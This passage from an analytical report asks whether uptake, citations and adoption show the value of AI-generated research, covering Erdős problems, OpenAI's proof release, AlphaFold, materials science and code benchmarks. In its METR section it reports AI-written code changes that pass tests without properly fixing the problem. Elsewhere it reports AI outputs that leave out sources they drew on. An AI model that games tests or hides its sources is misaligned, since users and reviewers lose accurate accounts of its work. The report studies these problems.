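Other references come from within the release, and in some cases the citing paper depends on the cited result. According to Xie's table, the paper showing that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have rational solutions relies on two other results from the release, including a theorem about modular forms at the prime 2. If that theorem were wrong, the paper would lose part of its support. Only one other family of the 38, on the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer formula, has an unqualified "yes" for dependence on other OpenAI papers. Several more depend on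 them only for corollaries or companion papers. Internal citations like these mainly help a reader decide what to check first.

The catalogue also includes cases like the one that worried Wood. The summary of the model's reasoning for a paper on charged particles mentions closely related work by Cheverry and Ibrahim six times, but the paper never cites it. Ignorance of the source can't explain such omissions.

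### A major result overtaken in weeks

The "quasi-Riemann" paper, which four others in the release cite, shows how quickly a citation record can become uninformative. The Riemann hypothesis says that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which encode how the primes are distributed, have real part 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could not rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. OpenAI's paper proved that no zero of the zeta function, or of the wider family of Dirichlet L-functions, has a real part above 7/8.

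In November mathematicians and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis itself. The October paper could therefore end up with few outside citations, although for a few weeks it was the strongest result of its kind on one of the most studied questions in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis does not by itself cover Dirichlet L-functions, so the paper's results on them may remain useful. Xie provisionally judged that the argument combined known tools in a new way, which other mathematicians may still use.

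### Why silence says little when readers are scarce

Most of the papers in the release will probably get no follow-up work, however good they are. If an expert needs one month to read a manuscript carefully, reading all 722 once would take 60 years of expert time.

Let *r* be the share of papers that get a careful outside reader. Suppose that a significant paper, once read, attracts follow-up work with probability *a*, and any other paper with probability *b*. Silence then changes the odds that a paper is significant by a factor of

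(1 − ra) / (1 − rb)

which approaches 1 as *r* falls. Follow-up work changes the odds by a/b, whatever *r* is. With the illustrative figures used earlier, 5% of papers are significant, *a* is 40% and *b* is 2%:

| Share of papers read | Chance of significance without follow-up work | Chance of significance with follow-up work |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.1% | 51% |
| 10% | 4.8% | 51% |
| 1% | 5.0% | 51% |

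At 10%, a lack of follow-up work lowers the chance that a paper is significant only from 5% to 4.8%. On these assumptions, the release would contain about 36 significant papers, about 35 of which would attract no follow-up work. The 10% is a guess, though it happens to match the share of families in Xie's catalogue.

Readers don't choose papers at random. Suppose they can spot promising papers, and read 30% of the significant ones but only 9% of the rest. A paper without follow-up work then still has a 4.4% chance of being significant. Follow-up work becomes more informative, and a paper that has it has a 78% chance of being significant. Better selection therefore helps mainly in judging the papers that people do take up.

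A lack of follow-up work would have been more informative for the unit distance proof than for most of the October papers, because nine experts had read the proof closely and many others knew the problem well. If none of them had found a use for its method after a few years, that would have been fair evidence that the method had no further use. For most of the October papers, one would first have to find out whether anybody had read them.

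### Rules for releasing AI-generated proofs

OpenAI put the October papers in a GitHub repository with protocols for citing and revising them. These protocols matter because the contents change after release. OpenAI promised to add formal proofs as it obtained them, and Xie's review had to use a single snapshot of the repository to compare statements. A citation that doesn't identify a version may later point to a different argument from the one the citing author read.

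OpenAI drew on advice from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence at the Institute for Advanced Study. A week before the release, the group had published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), after receiving more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians. The group first asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. If companies do so anyway and a mathematician fully understands the resulting paper, the group says that person should treat it like any other paper by posting it, submitting it to a journal and giving talks about it.

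For papers that nobody yet understands, several of the recommendations would make uptake easier to measure:

- The company should search the literature and cite the sources of ideas, even if its model rediscovered them independently.
- The papers should go into a scholarly repository that no AI company controls, with permanent identifiers and a record of every change.
- The company should explain how it chose the problems and how many of comparable difficulty its models failed to solve.
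- It should publish the prompts, a summary of the reasoning and the estimated cost for each result.

OpenAI only partly followed this advice. It published statistics on attempted problems, estimates of computing cost and many formal proofs, but only ten summaries of the model's reasoning. It also used its own GitHub repository, but said it was exploring alternatives hosted by the mathematical community. If papers lack permanent identifiers, citation databases may not link references to them, which would make low citation counts even harder to interpret.

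The group also wants companies to pay for the work of understanding what they release, since that work otherwise falls to mathematicians who never asked for it. OpenAI has said that it will fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on major AI results. This should produce more readers, but it also weakens the link between uptake and value, because a mathematician may study a result partly because funding is available. The group recommends that existing non-profit institutions choose which results to support, rather than the companies or the group itself.

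## AI results that turned out to be known or trivial

Before mathematicians build on an AI-generated result, someone has to check whether it is new. Several results announced as discoveries were already in the literature, and others answered a trivial version of the question. In the best-documented cases, people found this out by searching or reading carefully, not from low uptake. This often took only hours, but sometimes several weeks.

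### Ten solutions that already existed

At the end of October 2025, Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems listed 1,105 questions and marked 685 of them as open. Earlier that month, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, had come across problem 339, which looked too easy to still be open. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that Sawhney asked ChatGPT about the problem, and it pointed to a published solution. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find solutions to nine more problems and partial results on others.

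Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced on social media that AI had found solutions to previously unsolved problems. The claim was quickly discredited, according to the online digest *AI and Math State of the Art*. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck conceded that "only solutions in the literature were found", Weil deleted the post, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode "embarrassing".

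The misunderstanding came from the word "open". Sawhney and Sellke explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that the label roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and didn't find one, not that anybody had tried hard to solve the problem. GPT-5 had done something useful by finding papers that earlier searches had missed, but it had not proved anything new.

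Two months later, on Christmas morning, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof for Erdős problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from a language model. Barreto believed it was the first Erdős problem that a model had solved autonomously before any human. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that within a few hours another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted he had made this mistake twice and asked the site's users to search the literature more carefully.

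By 4 January 2026, Barreto and Price had a solution to problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. Tao called it a milestone. But he added that people had found similar results with similar proofs, and that most earlier AI solutions had turned out to have a precedent in the literature.

### What Tao's list records

Tao had started a public wiki to keep track of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. It warns readers that the problems differ in difficulty by orders of magnitude, that an "open" problem may be one that nobody has examined, and that a published solution may surface after an AI system has found its own. The categories reflect the last of these warnings. Jiang and colleagues counted the entries in September 2026, by which time the wiki was no longer being updated and its data ended on 30 June:

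| Category | Problems |
|---|---|
| AI with little human involvement, no comparable earlier work found | 57 |
| AI with little human involvement, comparable earlier work found afterwards | 24 |
| AI with little human involvement, building on earlier work known beforehand | 37 |
| Humans and AI together | 116 |
| Literature search | 77 |
| Formalisation of a proof or result | 184 |

Two small categories cover help with rewriting (nine problems) and computation (three).

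The first two rows contain 81 problems for which nobody knew of comparable work when the AI system produced its answer. Somebody later found such work for 24 of them, about 30%. That share could rise, because an entry moves from the first row to the second whenever someone finds an earlier paper with comparable work. The share is not a failure rate for AI mathematics in general because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, the wiki includes partial, incorrect and unverified results, a problem can appear in several categories, and nobody recorded how many problems AI systems attempted without success.

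Even carefully curated lists of open problems contain some that are already solved or trivially solvable. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, removed one from group theory because the answer was already in the literature. It also rejected a version of Vaught's conjecture, a famous question in logic about how many countable models a theory can have. The conjecture says that if a theory has uncountably many countable models, it has as many as there are real numbers. A system could have "solved" this version in one line by assuming the continuum hypothesis, which says that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers.

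### From 700 open problems to four new answers

The wiki can't show how often AI systems fail or rediscover old results, because people mostly report successes. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account. It describes how Google DeepMind ran its mathematics system, Aletheia, on all 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's site marked as open in early December 2025. Aletheia writes a solution, checks it in ordinary mathematical language and revises it if it finds a fault. Mathematicians then examined the remaining solutions.

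| Stage | Problems left |
|---|---|
| Marked open and attempted | 700 |
| Aletheia returned a possibly correct answer | 212 |
| Left for specialists after a quick human screening | 27 |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 |
| No earlier solution found | 4 |

The team could conclusively grade 200 of the 212 answers. Of these, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but 50 of the 63 addressed a question that Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one. Aletheia had not been given the definitions on Bloom's site, so it sometimes chose the wrong meaning of a technical term. In other cases the site or Erdős had left out a condition. Problem 75 was non-trivial, and the site had copied it accurately from one of Erdős's papers. Aletheia solved it correctly as written, but outside experts then explained that the paper's wording was mistaken.

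A proof checker would not have caught any of these 50 answers, because each was correct for the question as Aletheia read it. Citation counts would not have helped much either, because trivial answers to misprinted questions would probably go uncited, as would most answers to the intended questions.

Of the 13 meaningful answers, nine were already known. In five of these cases, Aletheia reported that it had found the published solution. In the other four, it produced its own argument, and people later found a solution in the literature. Aletheia worked out at least part of an answer itself on eight problems, so half of those had a known solution.

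Two mathematicians had already answered Erdős problem 1089 in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without realising that Erdős had asked the question. Problem 397 was nearly identical to one from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Feng and colleagues read Aletheia's reasoning logs to make sure it had not copied the four solutions, but they couldn't rule out that it had absorbed them in training. They call this risk "subconscious plagiarism", where a model reproduces something it has learned without naming the source.

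Checking for earlier work was the hardest part of the project, harder than checking the proofs. The team at one point counted nine apparently new solutions. That number fell as they searched further and consulted outside experts, and it fell from five to four after the paper became public. All of these reductions came from questions about the literature, not from errors in the mathematics. Establishing that a result is known can therefore take weeks and many readers, though it took a few hours for problem 333.

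### How significant the four were

The same group proposed a scale of significance in a companion paper, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). It has five levels:

- Level 0 is negligible novelty, suitable for an Olympiad or as an exercise for doctoral students.
- Level 1 is a new result that falls short of a research paper.
- Level 2 is a result that a reputable research journal would publish.
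- Level 3 is a major advance, of the kind that appears in the top five general mathematics journals.
- Level 4 is a landmark of generational importance, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

A separate scale records how much of the work the AI did, so that a minor theorem doesn't look important just because the AI proved it largely on its own. Level 2 is very wide because the group didn't want to rank ordinary human papers against one another.

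The group rated three of the four new Erdős solutions level 0. It rated the fourth level 1; this was for problem 1051, which is about whether the sum of a certain type of rapidly shrinking series must be irrational. It gave level 2 to a paper on constants in arithmetic geometry, whose mathematical content Aletheia produced without human help. DeepMind was rating its own system, but the ratings are modest enough that it doesn't seem to have inflated them out of self-interest. Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult, and that the right expert could easily have solved any of them, except perhaps 1051.

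Uptake gave a similar ranking for problem 1051, which led to a research paper that generalises the result. But four of that paper's five authors had also worked on the Aletheia study, so it is weak evidence of outside interest. Solutions can also lead to follow-up work without being very novel. GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions to problems 401, 728 and 729 closely followed earlier human arguments and seem to owe a good deal to the mathematician Carl Pomerance, who later explored these problems in a new paper. Counting that paper as uptake correctly shows that the solutions interested an expert, but not how much of their method was new.

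### Unacknowledged borrowing in research proposals

A known theorem is fairly easy to recognise once somebody finds the right paper. Outside mathematics, an old idea can be harder to spot because a language model can describe it in unfamiliar terms. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 specialists in language processing to assume that AI-written research documents contained plagiarism and to look for the sources.

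Gupta and Pruthi's sample had 50 documents. Thirty-six were new proposals that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote using a published idea-generation procedure by Si and colleagues. For each of 12 topics, a specialist received five proposals and assessed three. The other 14 were examples that developers had already chosen to showcase: four proposals from Si and colleagues and ten papers by The AI Scientist, a system that writes complete papers. The specialists scored each document from 1 to 5. A 5 meant the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 meant much of it combined two or three earlier works without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the researchers who wrote the supposed sources and corrected the scores based on their replies.

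The source authors confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents (24%). The figure was 36% when cases in which Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach the source authors were included. The confirmed rate was higher among the showcased examples (five of 14) than among the new proposals (seven of 36), so the developers had not removed the borrowed documents when they selected good examples.

One showcased proposal described a "resonance graph" for measuring a language model's uncertainty. An earlier paper had used the same method but called the graph a weighted adjacency matrix, and its authors agreed that the two methods matched. The original study's reviewers, who were also specialists, had assessed the proposal for novelty without noticing the match, but nobody had asked them to look for a source.

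The 24% figure is rather uncertain, since a result from 50 documents is consistent with a rate anywhere from about 14% to 37%. Specialists who expect plagiarism may also see it too readily, and in four cases the source authors lowered a score by two or more points. The study does show that an ordinary review can miss borrowing, but without a human comparison group it doesn't show that AI systems borrow more than people do. Specialists who searched human proposals with the same suspicion might have found plenty of borrowing there too.

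Software was worse at detecting plagiarism than the specialists who suspected it. The idea-generation procedure included a plagiarism check, which discarded only about 1% of proposals and passed the borrowed ones. To test such checks, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. GPT-4o and Claude each recognised about 89% of the matches when given both the proposal and its source, but caught only 68.5% and 51.3% respectively when they had to find the source through an academic search engine. OpenScholar, a scholarly search system, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 that Gupta and Pruthi tried. The main difficulty was therefore finding the right paper, as it was for the Erdős problems. These models were from 2024, and newer ones with better search tools would probably do better.

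### Disputed discoveries in materials science

None of the proposals or minor Erdős solutions had been cited much when people found the earlier work. In materials science, some disputed results attracted a great deal of attention. In November 2023 *Nature* published two papers on the same day. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented GNoME, a system that predicts which crystals would be stable. It produced 2.2 million candidates, of which they listed about 380,000 as the most stable. In the other paper, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that mixes and heats powders and identifies the products from their X-ray patterns. They reported that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

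Chemists publicly questioned the A-Lab's X-ray analysis within days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed the products in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. One common fault was neglecting disorder. The predictions gave each element its own positions in the crystal, but in real samples similar elements often share positions at random. A predicted ordered compound can therefore be missing from the databases even though chemists have known its disordered version for decades. An automatic search for the exact predicted structure would miss the match, but a solid-state chemist would know to look for it. Leeman and colleagues thought that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds.

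Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, replied that the paper was meant to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better. This is a fair defence of the laboratory as engineering, but it doesn't support the claim that the compounds were new.

The objection to GNoME was more about usefulness. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined GNoME's list of predicted crystals and found scant evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many contained rare radioactive elements, so a practical use is hard to imagine. DeepMind stood by its claims and pointed out that other scientists had independently made hundreds of the crystals. That supports the accuracy of the predictions but isn't evidence of uptake, because those scientists were not acting on GNoME's predictions.

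A similar dispute followed over MatterGen, a Microsoft system that designs crystals with requested properties. To show that the system worked, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) had one of its designs, an oxide of tantalum and chromium, made in a laboratory. Juelsholt (2025) then argued that the product was a disordered compound that chemists had first reported in 1972 and that was in MatterGen's training data. The developers had reported that the tantalum and chromium atoms in the sample were mixed, but they and Juelsholt disagreed about whether such a sample could count as a new material.

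While these arguments went on, the GNoME and A-Lab papers each collected hundreds of citations. Some came from critics, and others from researchers who wanted an example of AI in chemistry or were building their own automated laboratories. The methods may well deserve this attention, but a citation goes to the whole paper, so the total can't show that readers accepted its list of new compounds. Someone who ranked compounds by citations would have put the A-Lab's far above a genuinely new one reported in an obscure journal.

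### Why low uptake would not have exposed them

Finding the 1977 paper on problem 333 settles the question of priority, whatever anyone thinks of the new proof. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, since the number of Aletheia solutions considered new has shrunk. A citation count can't show whether a result is new. A known result may attract many citations because readers don't know the older source or find the new version easier to use, and a new result may attract none.

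Whether a person or an AI finds it, a solution to one of the more obscure Erdős problems is rarely worth submitting to a journal, and later papers rarely cite it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that most are individual problems whose solutions needn't have wider implications. Feng and colleagues think it plausible that people found all of the apparently new AI solutions years ago but never published them because they seemed unimportant.

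A lack of citations can be weak evidence that an AI result is known or trivial. As a hypothetical example, suppose half of a batch of AI solutions are known or trivial, and the other half are new but interest only a few specialists. If 95% of the first group and 90% of the second have no citations after two years, an uncited solution has a 51% chance of being known or trivial, compared with 50% before anyone checked the citations.

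Now suppose that the first group consists only of known results, and that a literature search flags 70% of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the new ones. A flagged result then has a 97% chance of being known, and an unflagged one has a 23% chance. This search is far more informative than two years of citations, and it can begin on the day of release.

A longer citation window wouldn't help much if both groups remain almost entirely uncited. A larger batch would make it easier to compare the groups' averages, but someone would first have to use another method to sort the solutions into known and new. A literature search also wouldn't separate a new but trivial solution from a new and difficult one. Feng and colleagues relied on specialists for that, who could recognise an exercise for a doctoral student without waiting for citations.

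## Adoption of AI results in software, laboratories and industry

People who use a result in practice usually risk more than those who only cite it, so adoption should be the most trustworthy kind of uptake. Its strength as evidence depends on who adopts the result, what they risk and what they would have done without it.

### AlphaFold users and similar non-users

The AI system with the longest record of adoption is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins from their amino acid sequences. A protein's shape largely determines what it does in a cell, and finding one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost around $100,000. Biologists have had access to a large public collection of AlphaFold2's predictions since July 2021.

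In *AI in Science*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) compared people and papers that built on AlphaFold2 with the rest of structural biology. They matched researchers and laboratories on publication history, discipline, location and work on COVID-19, then compared how their output changed over time. The table shows how AlphaFold2 users differed from the comparison group.

| Outcome | Papers | Researchers | Laboratories |
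|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental structures deposited | higher | +45% | +27% |
| Citations in clinical articles | about double | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Citations in patents | +37% | +23% | +34% |

The structure figures are the most striking because depositing an experimental structure takes laboratory work. The evidence of medical and commercial use is weaker. Papers and researchers that built on other recent methods of predicting protein structures had similar gains in patent citations, so most of that advantage isn't specific to AlphaFold2. Google DeepMind (2025) highlights the doubled clinical citations in its account of AlphaFold's impact, but Innovation Growth Lab, the research group behind the study, describes the effect on applied innovation as "moderate and mixed" in *AI and science are colliding*. DeepMind supported the study, though Innovation Growth Lab's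 *AI in Science* page says the group kept full control of the methodology.

In this study, "use" means citation. Once researchers have a citation link to AlphaFold2, they count as users in every later quarter, even if they never open the database again. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson estimate that 68% of papers citing AlphaFold2 drew on it directly for their methods, so roughly a third may only have mentioned it.

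They also acknowledge that they can't establish cause and effect, because researchers chose whether to adopt the tool. Their best argument against simple selection is that researchers who took up other new methods did not deposit many more structures, which they would have done if productive researchers simply adopted every new method. This weakens the selection explanation but doesn't rule out a problem of timing. A biologist who is about to finish several structures has several chances to cite AlphaFold2, so a burst of deposits can lead to the citation rather than result from it.

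### Effects on the whole field

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that the total number of experimental structures has barely changed since 2021, though it might have been expected to rise if AlphaFold2 made its users so much more productive.

The two findings can both be true, because a large increase in users' output can add little to the field's total. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, linked 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024 to papers that cite AlphaFold2. If the tool increased those deposits by 45%, it would have raised the field's total by only about 7%, which ordinary variation from year to year could hide. The calculation is rough, since users also deposit structures in papers that don't cite AlphaFold2.

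Hill and Stein also found direct evidence of use that doesn't rely on citations. In X-ray crystallography, researchers fire X-rays at a crystallised protein and work backwards from the resulting pattern to the protein's shape. This is much easier when they start from the known shape of a similar protein, a technique called molecular replacement. An AlphaFold2 prediction can serve as the starting shape when no similar protein has a known structure. For proteins with no known relatives, use of the technique rose by 21 percentage points after July 2021.

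Researchers who use molecular replacement often record where their starting shape came from. By the end of the study period, more than half of the recorded starting shapes for proteins without a close known relative came from AlphaFold2, compared with about 10% for other proteins. This is some of the best evidence of adoption for any AI result, because the records show the specific step in which people relied on the prediction, and people used it most where the alternatives were worst.

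Hill and Stein studied AlphaFold2's effects beyond structural biology by comparing proteins rather than researchers. AlphaFold2 supplied predictions for all 546,646 proteins in their sample, but these added little where an experimental structure already existed. After 2021, research papers about proteins that had lacked an experimental structure increased by 16% to 25% relative to papers about proteins that had one, and the relative increase reached 35% to 40% by 2024. Because the predictions for both groups arrived at the same time, this comparison avoids the problem that better researchers may choose better tools.

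The comparison still assumes that research on the two groups would have grown at the same rate without AlphaFold2. This is a strong assumption because the solved proteins had already attracted 9 to 18 times as many papers on average as the other group, but the similar trends before 2021 support it.

Only about 2% of the protein papers from 2024 cited one of the main AlphaFold papers. The rate was about 50% higher for previously unsolved proteins, but still far too low to account for the estimated increase in research. Either most scientists who benefited from the predictions didn't cite them, or something else caused part of the increase. Hill and Stein suspect that authors often neglect to cite the tool. If they are right, a citation count misses most of AlphaFold2's use, even though its main paper has tens of thousands of citations.

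The increase did not extend to early drug research. Hill and Stein looked at published tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein, one of the first steps in finding a drug, and saw no clear shift towards the newly predicted proteins by 2024. The estimates are noisy, and companies keep many such tests private. One likely reason is that before starting a drug project, researchers need to know not only a protein's shape but also what it does and whether it matters in a disease. Hill and Stein found that basic research of this kind is growing. A funder who judged AlphaFold2 by drug development after three years could have concluded too early that it had little value there.

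Adoption can also make a useful tool look harmful. Sun and colleagues found that structures from papers citing AlphaFold2 fitted their experimental data less well than other structures did. But those papers also started with blurrier data, and the difference disappeared when they compared structures with equally sharp data. Researchers probably used AlphaFold2 on harder proteins. The share of experimental work on novel proteins, which had long been declining, also stopped falling after AlphaFold2's release, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 percentage points above the earlier trend.

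### Algorithms found by AI

In October 2022 Google DeepMind published AlphaTensor, a system that searches for ways to multiply small matrices with fewer multiplications of individual numbers. The textbook method takes 125 multiplications for two 5-by-5 matrices. AlphaTensor found a method that takes 96 in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1. Within days, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reduced this to 95, in a note whose title refers to AlphaTensor's algorithm by its authors' initials.

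*Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Moosbauer, December 2022) described a general search method that treats every correct multiplication scheme as a point in a network. A "flip" leads from one correct scheme to another, and a "reduction" leads to a scheme with fewer multiplications. The program moves through the network at random until it finds a reduction. It can start from the textbook method, so it doesn't need AlphaTensor's scheme.

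Other researchers then improved the search, as *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F₂* (2026) describes. Arai, Ichikawa and Hukushima added a third kind of move that helps the program escape dead ends, and Moosbauer and Poole restricted the search to symmetric schemes. Both changes led to new records for 5-by-5 matrices, and the second also improved the record for 6-by-6 matrices.

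AlphaTensor's 5-by-5 scheme was therefore obsolete almost immediately, but its publication drew attention to a problem on which people could make quick progress. OpenAI's unit distance proof had a similar effect on the sum-product problem. Measuring AlphaTensor's value by whether anyone still uses its best-known scheme would miss that influence, but counting every later record would credit it for a search method that works without it. These records also concern small matrices of fixed size, unlike OpenAI's 2026 result on very large ones.

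AlphaDev, a DeepMind system, found shorter sequences of processor instructions for sorting a few items. In 2023 DeepMind reported that LLVM, an open-source software project, had added them to its standard C++ library. This counts as adoption by outsiders because the library's maintainers had to accept the change. Programs that use the library can then run the new routines without their programmers choosing them, so a vast number of runs may reflect a single decision to merge a small piece of code.

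AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to propose and improve programs. Google reported that one of these programs, a rule for assigning jobs to computers in its data centres, recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. Google both produced and adopted the rule. It had good reason to test the rule carefully, since a bad one could disrupt its services and a saving of that size would be worth a great deal. But the evidence comes from Google, and outsiders can't easily check how much its engineers could have saved without AlphaEvolve or whether a better rule has since replaced this one.

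The earlier model of costly signals shows why adoption by the producer needs more care. In that model, an outsider adopts a result only if the expected gain, *pV*, exceeds the cost, *c*. A producer may also gain something, *R*, from being able to advertise that the result is in use. The condition becomes

pV + R > c

If the publicity from adopting an AI-generated result is worth more to its producer than adoption costs, the producer will adopt the result even if it has no chance of proving useful. Publicity probably can't cover the cost of adoption in a critical system such as Google's job scheduler, but it may in a demonstration project or an optional feature.

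### Code that passes tests but not review

Maintainers of open-source software decide every day whether to adopt other people's work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used maintainers' judgement to check a popular benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark contains 500 real problems from open-source projects, and an AI system succeeds if its proposed change passes a set of automatic tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes.

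In a METR study, maintainers reviewed code changes without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written each one. They accepted about 68% of the 47 human-written changes, all of which the projects had already merged, and between about a third and a half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests. METR used the 68% figure to adjust for strict or inconsistent reviewing, and still concluded that maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed.

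Some of the rejected changes fixed the problem but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Some broke other parts of the program, and others passed the tests without properly fixing the problem. GPT-5's changes had more code quality problems than those from Anthropic's models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on the earlier Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality.

This comparison does not treat people and AI equally. The human authors could usually revise their work after feedback, while the AI systems had one attempt, but METR favoured the AI systems by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests. The maintainers' decisions were also hypothetical. The newest model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, dates from 2025, and current models may do considerably better.

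Maintainers found faults that the tests missed, so their judgement adds information. But they also rejected about a third of the human changes that their own projects had once accepted. They rated all the human changes, including those they accepted, as about 90% of the way to acceptable on average, so many of the rejections were probably over small matters on which another maintainer might have been more lenient. One rejection is therefore weak evidence that a change is bad, just as one rejection by a conference committee is weak evidence that a paper is bad.

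Acceptance doesn't show that a change is significant either. The original human changes averaged about 17 lines, and a small, correct fix may be worth merging even if it doesn't change what anyone else can do.

### More code, but not more use

A project can also adopt a lot of AI-written code without producing anything that more people want. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who started using AI tools with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own.

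| Output | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 |
| Proposed changes ("pull requests") | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, while releases rose by only 30%. The figure for releases leaves out any contribution from agents that work on their own, because Demirer and colleagues could not measure the agents' effect on releases and set it to zero. The pattern doesn't depend on this choice, because it also appears for autocomplete alone, where lines of code rose by 228%, commits by 36% and releases by 10%.

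Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work, such as reviewing and planning. They estimate that code is such a poor substitute for this work that even an unlimited supply would raise the next stage's output by only about 59% if people did no more work there. The model is simple and they fitted it only to the autocomplete data, but AI-generated proofs share the problem it describes, because producing more of them does little for mathematics if the number of people who can absorb them stays the same.

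The number of people using new software did not rise with the supply. The number of new apps in Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. Demirer and colleagues used ratings because they could not see downloads in Apple's store. In Google's Play Store, where they could estimate use from downloads, total use of new apps was also roughly flat. Downloads of new extensions for Google's Chrome browser fell, but they had been falling before AI agents became common.

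Many of the additional apps attracted almost nobody. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues take this as evidence that the extra apps did not help people find software better suited to their needs. That conclusion seems too strong, because some of the extra apps may still have found an audience. For example, if monthly releases doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number of apps with at least ten ratings would still rise from 8,400 to 11,200.

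Demirer and colleagues say their data can't separate two possible causes of flat total use. The new apps may be poor, or people may have no more time to discover and try them. If that time is fixed, total use will stay flat even when the average new app gets better. The store data also don't identify which apps developers built with AI. So although the data are good evidence against equating output with value, they help little in judging the value of any particular AI-written program.

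### Why scientists adopt some ideas and not others

Adopters may also prefer a result for reasons other than merit. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, investigated this by asking scientists about AI ideas in their own specialties. They started with 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science:

1. A language model extracted each paper's research question, its background and the authors' own hypotheses.
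2. The team removed background passages that gave away the authors' hypotheses.
3. It gave the question and background to 26 AI systems and asked for new hypotheses.
4. Authors received five clearly different AI hypotheses based on their own paper. They rated each for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their willingness to adopt it.

In all, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings. Each scientist rated several ideas, so Bao and colleagues could study why the same person preferred one idea to another, separately from some people's habit of giving high ratings.

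Bao and colleagues found that scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own hypotheses, even after the analysis controlled for their ratings of novelty, feasibility and probability. They call similarity the strongest single driver of adoption, with a coefficient of 1.28, compared with 0.31 for probability, 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty.

These coefficients are in different units, though, so their sizes can't be compared directly to tell which influence is strongest. The 1.28 is the predicted change in willingness when similarity rises by a full unit, roughly from unrelated to identical. The 0.31 is the predicted change for one extra point on the probability rating scale. A 0.2 difference in similarity between two ideas therefore changes predicted willingness by about 0.26 points, slightly less than one extra point for probability does.

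The scientists' preference for familiar ideas may not have been a bias, because they had already written a paper about their own hypothesis and may have had good evidence that similar ideas were right. They rated similar ideas as more probable and more feasible, though less novel. But similarity still mattered among ideas with equal ratings. Familiar ideas may be easier to pursue with a laboratory's existing skills and equipment, or people may simply like their own ideas. In either case, adoption partly measures how well an idea suits the adopter.

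Higher-status scientists were less willing to adopt AI ideas, though the effect was modest. The most cited scientists in a field scored about 0.16 points lower on a nine-point scale than the least cited, and the effect was strongest in social science. Status did not affect how scientists rated the ideas' quality. Adoption therefore does not measure merit alone, because scientists who thought equally well of an idea differed in whether they would use it. Higher-status scientists may dislike AI ideas, or they may already have more promising projects than they can pursue. In the model of costly signals, the second explanation means a larger *c*, since taking up one project means giving up a better alternative.

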